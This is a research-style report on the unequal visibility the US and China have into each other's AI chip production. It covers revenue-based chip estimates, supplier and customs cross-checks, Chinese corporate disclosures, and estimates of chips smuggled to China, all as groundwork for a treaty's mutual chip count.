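# Unequal visibility into US and Chinese AI chip production, and what it means for a mutual count

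## What a mutual count of AI chips requires

In a mutual count of AI chips, or mutual accounting, two states each declare the AI chips they make and hold, and each can check the other's declaration. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. These chips are costly and specialized, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, so most proposals to limit AI development by treaty begin with the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It caps the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors could enforce that cap only if they knew how many chips existed and where they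 were.

The United States and China would have to lead any such agreement, because most frontier AI development happens there. The two countries have unequal visibility into each other. Visibility here means how closely an outside party can estimate a country's chip output or stock without that country's help. Much of the inequality comes from how the chips are made and who makes them.

### From design to data center

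Nvidia, an American company, designs its Blackwell processors and sends the designs to TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan that manufactures chips other companies design. In a fab, a plant that processes silicon wafers, machines print circuits onto each wafer layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab's capacity is usually given in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. TSMC cuts each finished wafer into dies, single pieces of patterned silicon no larger than about 850 square millimeters.

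The share of those dies that work, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, a process that yields 70% good dies at 137 square millimeters, the size of a Huawei phone processor, would yield about 12% at 800 square millimeters. So an outsider who knew exactly how many wafers a plant starts could still be far off in estimating how many working chips it makes.

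The logic die, which does the arithmetic, also needs a fast supply of data. Most leading AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into a finished chip, and TSMC dominates this step too. A Blackwell package holds two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so the number of dies does not equal the number of chips. Packages can also fail, so yield matters again here. Server makers then build the tested packages into racks, 72 to a rack in Nvidia's current design, and the racks go to data centers.

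The Chinese chain has the same steps but different firms. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the logic dies. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in volume. China is relatively strong in packaging, where firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience in contract assembly.

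The US and Chinese supply chains overlap. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory inside the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. A count of only Chinese fabs' output would have missed many of the chips Huawei shipped that year.

### One unit for unlike chips

A treaty that counted a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip as one each would mean little, since their performance differs several times over. Analysts therefore convert both into H100-equivalents (H100e), computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model that began shipping in 2022. The usual formula is:

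H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Analysts convert chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. The 8-bit format is a low-precision number format common in AI. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, analysts compare 16-bit speeds instead. In Epoch AI's example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100e. A million of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would come to about half a million H100e.

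The formula omits memory, networking and software, which is a weakness. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute die and therefore the same rating, but one moves data from memory at 4 terabytes per second and the other at 1.6. That difference can matter more than arithmetic speed when a model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Software further widens the gap between rated and real performance. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

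Negotiators would have reason to argue over which unit to count in. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in H100e but 3.2% by memory bandwidth. Scher and colleagues choose H100e because they think operations per second matter most. That is a fair choice for a cap on training but a weaker one for a limit on running models. Under their draft, each party's register would list chips by type and quantity, so both sides could recalculate the totals with another formula.

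Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 production at about 23 million H100e and Huawei's at about 0.88 million. These figures don't cover either country's full production, because Google and others also design AI chips in the United States, and Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that China's own chip designers produce.

### The accounting identity

Any count of a country's chips, whoever makes it, rests on one piece of bookkeeping:

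Stock now = earlier stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers each entry. Parties would submit a register of their chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start and update it at least every 90 days. Monitors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation. Any transfer, domestic or international, would need 14 days' notice and approval. Broken or surplus chips would still count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction, so a party could not write off chips it had moved elsewhere.

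Without a treaty, an outsider has to estimate every entry, sometimes from weak evidence, as with China's imports. The US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But approved chips are not necessarily delivered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Approvals also exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. The gap between those two figures is larger than Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026.

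To use the identity, a treaty would also have to say whether a chip counts as produced in the country where it was designed or the country where it was made. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so if the place of manufacture decides, a chip that ends up in Texas is an American import. Nvidia also sells worldwide, so the output of American designers is much larger than what stays in the United States. The treaty would probably need some arrangement with Taiwan as well. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where Taiwan admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

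Production deserves the most care, because errors in it carry over into the stock. Suppose a country makes one million H100e a year, and a foreign analyst who has misjudged the yield estimates 800,000. After three years, the analyst's estimate of the stock is 600,000 too low. Analysts tend to reuse a wrong yield assumption from year to year, so the errors add up in the same direction. If the yearly errors were random and independent, some would cancel, and a typical error after three years would be about 350,000 (200,000 times the square root of three).

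AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so an error in the estimate of one year's output drops out of the total when those chips are retired, provided the observer can tell that they have been. While output is growing, though, the newest chips are the most numerous, and the same percentage error leaves more of them uncounted each year. An error in the opening stock enters the count only once, but it stays in every later total until those first chips are retired.

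### Seeing production, location and use

A state needs different evidence to establish how many chips its rival has made, where they are, and what they compute, so it could know the number without the locations, or the locations without the use. Public knowledge of the three is very uneven.

Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them but had identified the facilities that house only 15%, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A determined search would locate more, because the researchers looked only for large sites and used public sources. Intelligence agencies also have what arms-control treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, used without entering the other side's territory. Even so, it is easier to trace a chip to its owner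 than to find the building it is in.

Production is also the better place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if monitors follow every new chip from the fab into a declared facility, they need to search only for hidden chips made before the agreement began. These chips, which a state already holds and leaves out of its declaration, are its undeclared stock. Good production figures help with this search too, because a state cannot hide more chips than it has made or acquired. Where direct figures are missing, analysts can sometimes set a production bound, a ceiling on output calculated from the supply of a necessary input such as HBM.

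In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise advise governments to track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. A covert data center may be hard to detect, and inspecting any single site reveals less as developers get better at spreading one training run across many sites. The chip supply chain, however, runs through few companies. This argument is strongest for chips that pass through TSMC and weaker for the Chinese supply chain, whose facilities inspectors have never entered.

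Use is even harder to determine, partly because most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centers abroad, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in November 2026. Those chips would belong in China's total if the treaty counted by user, and in another country's if it counted by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses such computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. A limit on training would require this information, unlike a simple count of chips.

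### Why the problem runs both ways

The US government has good information about its own side's AI chip production but poor information about China's. Nvidia and its main suppliers publish accounts, and American officials can ask them for more. Huawei and SMIC disclose little, so outsiders have to infer their production from machines, wafers and memory. This would give China the informational advantage, because the Chinese government can read the same American filings as anyone else.

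But Beijing has to decide whether to believe records written by American companies, and a US government that meant to hide chips would want those records to be incomplete. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they think this suspicion could undermine an entire agreement that relied on voluntary declarations.

Because Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei, Beijing would need a far more precise count than Washington to be equally sure that a given amount had not gone missing. A 4% error in Nvidia's 2026 figure would be about 920,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire estimated output that year. A 50% error in Huawei's figure would be 440,000 H100e, less than 2% of Nvidia's output. Beijing would also have to get this precision from documents it has reason to doubt.

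Researchers have proposed several ways to build a count that both sides could accept. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and three would send inspectors into fabs. They assume honest implementation and leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is much of what makes a mutual count difficult.

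No government has adopted any of these schemes. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither announcement included a chip count. In Shenzhen Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are the main issue left over from Shenzhen.

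## Reconstructing American-designed chip output from company and trade records

American chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but they do publish revenue, and analysts and reporters have gathered a good deal of evidence about prices. Dividing revenue by price gives a rough count. Epoch AI's public dataset, *AI Chip Sales*, uses this method wherever companies release enough data. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer.

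### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue of the data center division, which sells all the company's mainstream AI chips but not its gaming or car chips. Nvidia splits that revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips), and Epoch counts only the compute revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion, or 89%. Over the next three quarters, its share was 84%. Epoch then subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services.

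The next step is to divide the compute revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give partial figures on earnings calls. For example, Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion, about a third of data center sales, in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter.

Price is the weakest input. Published estimates for the Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200) run from $20,000 to $40,000 a chip. Some are for a bare chip and others for a chip's share of a complete server, and one analysis put the price of an eight-chip server at 38% more than the chips alone. Nvidia collects only part of that premium, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. Epoch therefore sets a price range for each model and year. It uses $22,000 to $30,000 for Hopper chips in 2025, and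 $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip, when Nvidia sells it in racks. Epoch describes the second range as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of what its sources suggested.

A simulation then draws random values from all these ranges, divides revenue by price, and repeats this many times to get a median and an interval. The last step converts the chip counts into H100e, with each B200 counting as about 2.5.

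Epoch could check its model against totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell processors through October, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counted dies, and each chip contains two, so it was equivalent to 3 million chips. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% below Huang's figure, a gap too large to be explained by rounding, and Epoch left it unresolved.

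The Hopper estimate closely matches the figure Nvidia's Huang gave, but it can't independently confirm that figure. According to Epoch AI's log of changes, the researchers fixed a bug in January 2026 and found that the corrected Hopper count was higher than Nvidia's. They then raised their price assumptions, which brought the total back almost to where it had been. The adjustment was sensible, since Huang knew the real number, but it made the estimate depend on his figure.

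### Nvidia's November 2026 results

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Dividing the data center revenue by $40,000, a middling price for a Blackwell chip, gives about 2.7 million chips. Yet Epoch AI's figure for the whole of 2026 is about 5.9 million, which averages just under 1.5 million a quarter. Much of the gap comes from shortcuts in the quick division:

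| Revenue counted | Amount | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data center revenue | $107.7 billion | $40,000 | 2.69 million |
| Compute only (82.5%) | $88.9 billion | $40,000 | 2.22 million |
| Compute hardware only (97% of compute) | $86.2 billion | $40,000 | 2.15 million |
| Same, at the top of Epoch's range for B300s in racks | $86.2 billion | $49,000 | 1.76 million |
| Same, at a still higher price | $86.2 billion | $55,000 | 1.57 million |

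Excluding networking revenue lowers the chip count by almost half a million. Prices are higher in the last two rows because Nvidia sells most Blackwells in racks that also contain its general-purpose processors and other parts, and some of the revenue from those parts counts as compute revenue. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for racks of B300s, an upgraded Blackwell, although that price included networking.

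Timing explains a little more of the gap, because Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year and a quarter this late should be above the annual average. With steady growth, it would be about 7% above, or 1.58 million chips. At that volume, Nvidia would have earned roughly $55,000 of compute revenue per chip, more than Epoch has assumed for any Blackwell.

The product mix could account for that. Epoch estimates 23 million H100e for 2026, which over 5.9 million chips is 3.9 H100e each. A B200 is only about 2.5, so the estimate must include many chips that are newer and faster than Blackwell, and Nvidia presumably charges more for them. The 5.9 million figure may also be too low. Revenue alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Raising the assumed price from $40,000 to $55,000 lowers the estimate for a single quarter by nearly 600,000 chips. Even if these were all B200s, they would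 equal about 1.5 million H100e, well above Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026.

Epoch publishes 90% intervals with its estimates, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. The intervals don't cover chips that the dataset leaves out, including those from Intel and several startups and those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch thinks the omitted chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

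### Chips that never reach a market

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and for years used nearly all of them in its own data centers. It does not disclose how many it has, so outsiders have to estimate the number from the accounts of Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that custom processors made up 65% to 70% of AI chip revenue, which gives $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, said it had spent about $1 billion with Broadcom. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Converting this revenue into a number of chips requires a price per TPU, but TPUs have no list price. Epoch therefore estimates the production cost of each TPU from wafer, memory and packaging prices, then adds a profit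 margin for Broadcom of 50% to 65%. For the TPUv7, this produces a price between $9,800 and $14,700. Outside analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

Google also makes several TPU models at once, and they differ greatly in speed. When experts told Epoch that Google switches between models faster than Epoch had assumed, Epoch raised its estimate of the number of chips by 5% and its estimate of their total computing power by 36%. A treaty that counts in H100e would depend on the computing power estimate.

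Amazon's Trainium chips have been even harder to count. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s, mostly from satellite images and company statements about two large data center sites. In February Amazon said it had 1.4 million. A later version of the site-based model gave 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure was inside the range but close to the bottom. Estimates for Amazon's older chips vary even more, from 200,000 to a million for 2024.

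These in-house chips are no longer a small part of the total. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter and more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year.

### What the law requires

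American securities law requires a listed company to file audited annual accounts and less detailed reports during the year, and makes it liable if it misleads investors on anything material. Accounting standards require it to report revenue for each business segment, as management defines the segments, and the amount earned from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of sales, though it need not name that customer in its accounts. It does not have to report how many chips it sells, the price of each model, or the building where a chip ends up.

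This leaves management a lot of discretion over what to report. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in chips for general sale, reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as one data center figure. For 2024, Epoch had to rely on AMD's statement that AI chips had brought in more than $5 billion, and then guess how that revenue was spread over the year. When Google puts its own chips in its own data centers, it has no sale to report. It includes the cost in its total capital spending, along with buildings and power equipment.

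The rules also exist to protect investors, to whom an error of 50,000 chips might not matter. At $40,000 each, those chips would be worth $2 billion, less than 2% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. But if they were B200s, they would amount to 125,000 H100e.

### Checks from suppliers and buyers

Data from Nvidia's suppliers provide a partial check on its chip counts, because every chip uses wafers, memory and packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset that compares those inputs with the chip counts. Each quarter, TSMC breaks down its wafer revenue by generation of manufacturing process. Its 3-nanometer generation brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies 400,000 wafers at a price of about $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had estimated 385,000. In other quarters of 2025, the two estimates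 differed by up to 13%.

Epoch AI estimates memory in a similar way. SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in late 2024. Epoch divides the company's HBM revenue by its estimated market share to get the size of the whole market. The quarterly estimates are uncertain, but the total for 2025 can be compared with Micron's figure of $35 billion and Goldman Sachs's of $36 billion. Packaging is the least certain input because TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Analysts put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

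The components dataset uses chip counts from the sales dataset to calculate how many parts those chips would have needed. If Epoch had counted far too many chips, there would not have been enough parts to make them. A modest error would be hard to notice in this comparison, and so would an undercount, because the leftover parts could have gone to other customers.

Supplier records help expose a gap in sales figures, which omit chips that have been made but not yet sold. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes the logic die about ten weeks before the sale, but some chips wait much longer. According to Reuters, Nvidia was holding about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, apparently meant for China once Washington approved the exports. A count based on sales would have missed these chips, equivalent to about 700,000 H100e, but a treaty on production would have to include them.

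Buyers' accounts are less useful for counting chips, but they help show who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a dataset that divides the sales estimates among owners. Epoch's researchers compare analysts' figures for each large buyer with that company's capital spending, and make only slight adjustments as a result. By these estimates, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly TPUs, which Epoch put at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e.

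### Customs records

The obvious customs figures are badly misleading, even though TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan and customs records should therefore be an independent source. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of world imports. Those imports and domestic production together explained only half of the chips the country consumed. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on trade in AI goods reports the same problem with the customs code meant for graphics processors. American imports under that code are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply.

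AI chips mostly enter the United States inside servers, which have a different trade code from the chips themselves, and those servers often arrive indirectly. Mexico supplied 34.5% of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Taiwan 36%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. But Mexico also buys large numbers of servers from Taiwan. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, led by servers. Adding Taiwan's server exports and Mexico's together would therefore count some chips twice.

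Importing and exporting countries may also record different values for the same trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out which countries AI chips end up in. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. The method relies on almost all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026.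 China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of computing power, so the average chip there has roughly half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

In Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, about half the 10% customs figure for six months later. Epoch's figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies acquired, excluding smuggled ones, while the customs figure covers chips located in China, whoever owns them. ChinaTalk used a broader definition that includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It concluded that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, more than double the share in Epoch's data.

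### What Chinese companies disclose

Huawei is the company an outside analyst would most want to read about, but its employees own it through a union. It has no listed shares, so no stock exchange sets rules for what it must tell investors. Its annual report gives revenue for broad businesses such as network infrastructure, consumer devices and cloud services, but not for Ascend chips separately. An analyst therefore lacks revenue from AI chips, the figure the Nvidia method starts with.

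Epoch relies on other analysts' estimates of Huawei's output, which differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. Epoch suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. The chips' speed is also uncertain, with published ratings for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 trillion to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Yet Epoch's interval for Huawei's 2025 output is only 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents, proportionally narrower than most of its intervals for American chips. This looks too narrow given how far apart the sources are.

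SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Its quarterly reports give total revenue, capacity, utilization and wafer shipments. Until 2022 they also broke down revenue by process generation, as TSMC's still do, but they now break it down by wafer diameter. SMIC uses the larger wafers for many less advanced chips as well as its most advanced ones, so an outsider can no longer distinguish the wafers that might hold AI chips from the rest.

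Cambricon, one of the smaller designers, has been listed on the Shanghai exchange since 2020, and mainland rules call for manufacturers to give production and sales volumes in their annual reports. Cambricon reported that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Nvidia's filings don't give such exact figures. Epoch only had to subtract an estimated 7,200 cheap chips for small devices to get 110,000 AI chips sold. It used the report's growth rates to estimate about 25,000 AI chips for 2024. The performance of Cambricon's chips is less certain because public specifications for its main chip are sparse and inconsistent.

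More such figures should follow, because Moore Threads and MetaX, two makers of graphics processors, listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren, another, listed in Hong Kong the month after. ChinaTalk's cumulative counts are about 25,000 chips each for Moore Threads and MetaX and 12,000 for Biren. Together with Cambricon, the three companies account for about 56,000 H100e, or 6% of ChinaTalk's estimate of total output by Chinese designers. Most of the rest is Huawei's, and Huawei reports almost nothing useful for a count. The next largest producer, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, belongs to a listed company but poses much the same problem as Google's TPUs.

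American filings also reveal part of China's stock, because the foreign chips China bought legally came from listed American companies. ChinaTalk estimates these purchases at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, and is more confident in this figure than in any other part of its total. Its range for chips designed in China is wider, at 560,000 to 1.1 million.

Companies therefore disclose far more about American-designed chips than about Chinese ones, although the American record depends on voluntary disclosure more than one might expect. The law required companies to publish the revenue figures, but Huang's totals, Amazon's figure of 1.4 million and TSMC's breakdown by process were voluntary. These details corrected some of the largest errors or made the cross-checks possible. The companies could stop providing such details at any time, as SMIC did in 2022.

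## Chips that escape the traced supply chain

Sales and supplier records show how many chips American companies sold, but often not where the chips went after reaching a server maker or distributor. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had been sent to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*. An analyst who relied on Nvidia's revenue and Gigabyte's shipping records would get the right total but place those chips in Malaysia instead of China.

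American export controls have barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so buyers there have a strong reason to use intermediaries. Chinese dealers have told reporters that they work through shell companies abroad and relabel shipments as tea or toys.

### Estimating the smuggled total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers brought into China through 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the study estimates the total separately from each step.

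The first estimate starts with a dozen alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could find only about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e.

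The Megaspeed chips may not be missing. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling and that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the US government confirmed in November 2026 that it was investigating Megaspeed. Without Megaspeed, the documented total would fall to about 170,000 H100e.

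To get from these cases to a national total, Epoch AI discounts the allegations and then allows for smuggling that nobody has detected:

Smuggled total ≈ alleged total × share that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling assumed to come to light. In a simplified version of the calculation, counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which is the middle of the study's ranges, gives about 190,000 H100e. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, that falls to 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total rises to about 610,000. The study's full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

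With a detection rate of 10%, the same calculation gives 1.5 million, and with 80% it gives 190,000. These results span nearly all of the study's 90% range for this estimate, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate therefore depends more on the detection rate than on any detail of the cases, and that rate is mostly a guess. The researchers based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

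The second estimate multiplies the number of chip dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median for the two years is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is proportionally narrower than that of either estimate, and it may be too narrow because both draw on some of the same cases and news reports. The median number of physical chips is 466,000. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) compares a similar number to one or two leading AI supercomputers. The median in H100e would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

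An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, order in bulk from server makers, and re-export part of what they receive. The CNAS model extrapolates from known cases along those routes, while Epoch AI also uses an explicit detection rate to work backward from a list of cases.

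Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for 2024, fairly close to the CNAS figure. The gap is wider in computing power, where Epoch AI's estimate is 159,000 H100 equivalents and CNAS's is 103,000, because CNAS assumed more of the chips were older A100s. The agreement on chip numbers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took its 2024 assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

### The gap in Malaysian trade records

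Customs data offer a check that does not depend on which cases reporters and prosecutors find. Analysts compare two countries' records of the same trade, known as mirror data. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 chips, about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years.

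False export declarations could create such a gap. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI chip servers that were falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, so a smuggler has to deceive its customs officers. The importer in China has less reason to lie, because selling these chips is legal there.

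But the gap could also have innocent causes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records the country where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. This is how China can report 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does. If Malaysia also records the first destination, a Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore would widen the Malaysian gap without any smuggling. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can import freely.

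Prices help distinguish the two kinds of server. Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, calculate that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. However, the price jumped in 2026, so it is weaker evidence about the two years Juniewicz studied. For 2026, they find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade. They also conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, roughly what H100 and B200 servers use, that would be 830,000 to 1.15 million chips, about double Epoch AI's estimate through 2025. Much of their evidence is private data that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't easily check this figure.

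### Dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei got around the controls before there was a finished chip to smuggle. Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that TSMC had also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

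By then TSMC had already delivered many dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million to the matching design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at more than two million and said Huawei used shell companies to place the orders.

Either number would cover most or all of Huawei's output in this period. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one logic die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two. Together they would have needed 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of the dies, and others failed in packaging or may still be in storage, so TSMC's share is uncertain. Huawei also needed memory, and had stockpiled it from foreign suppliers.

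The case complicates the claim that allied supply chains are easy to trace. TSMC knew how many dies it had made and counted them in its revenue, but it was wrong about who they were for. The mistake came to light through a teardown of a chip that Huawei had already built.

### All the computing power China can use

ChinaTalk's count of the computing power available to China breaks down as follows:

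| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
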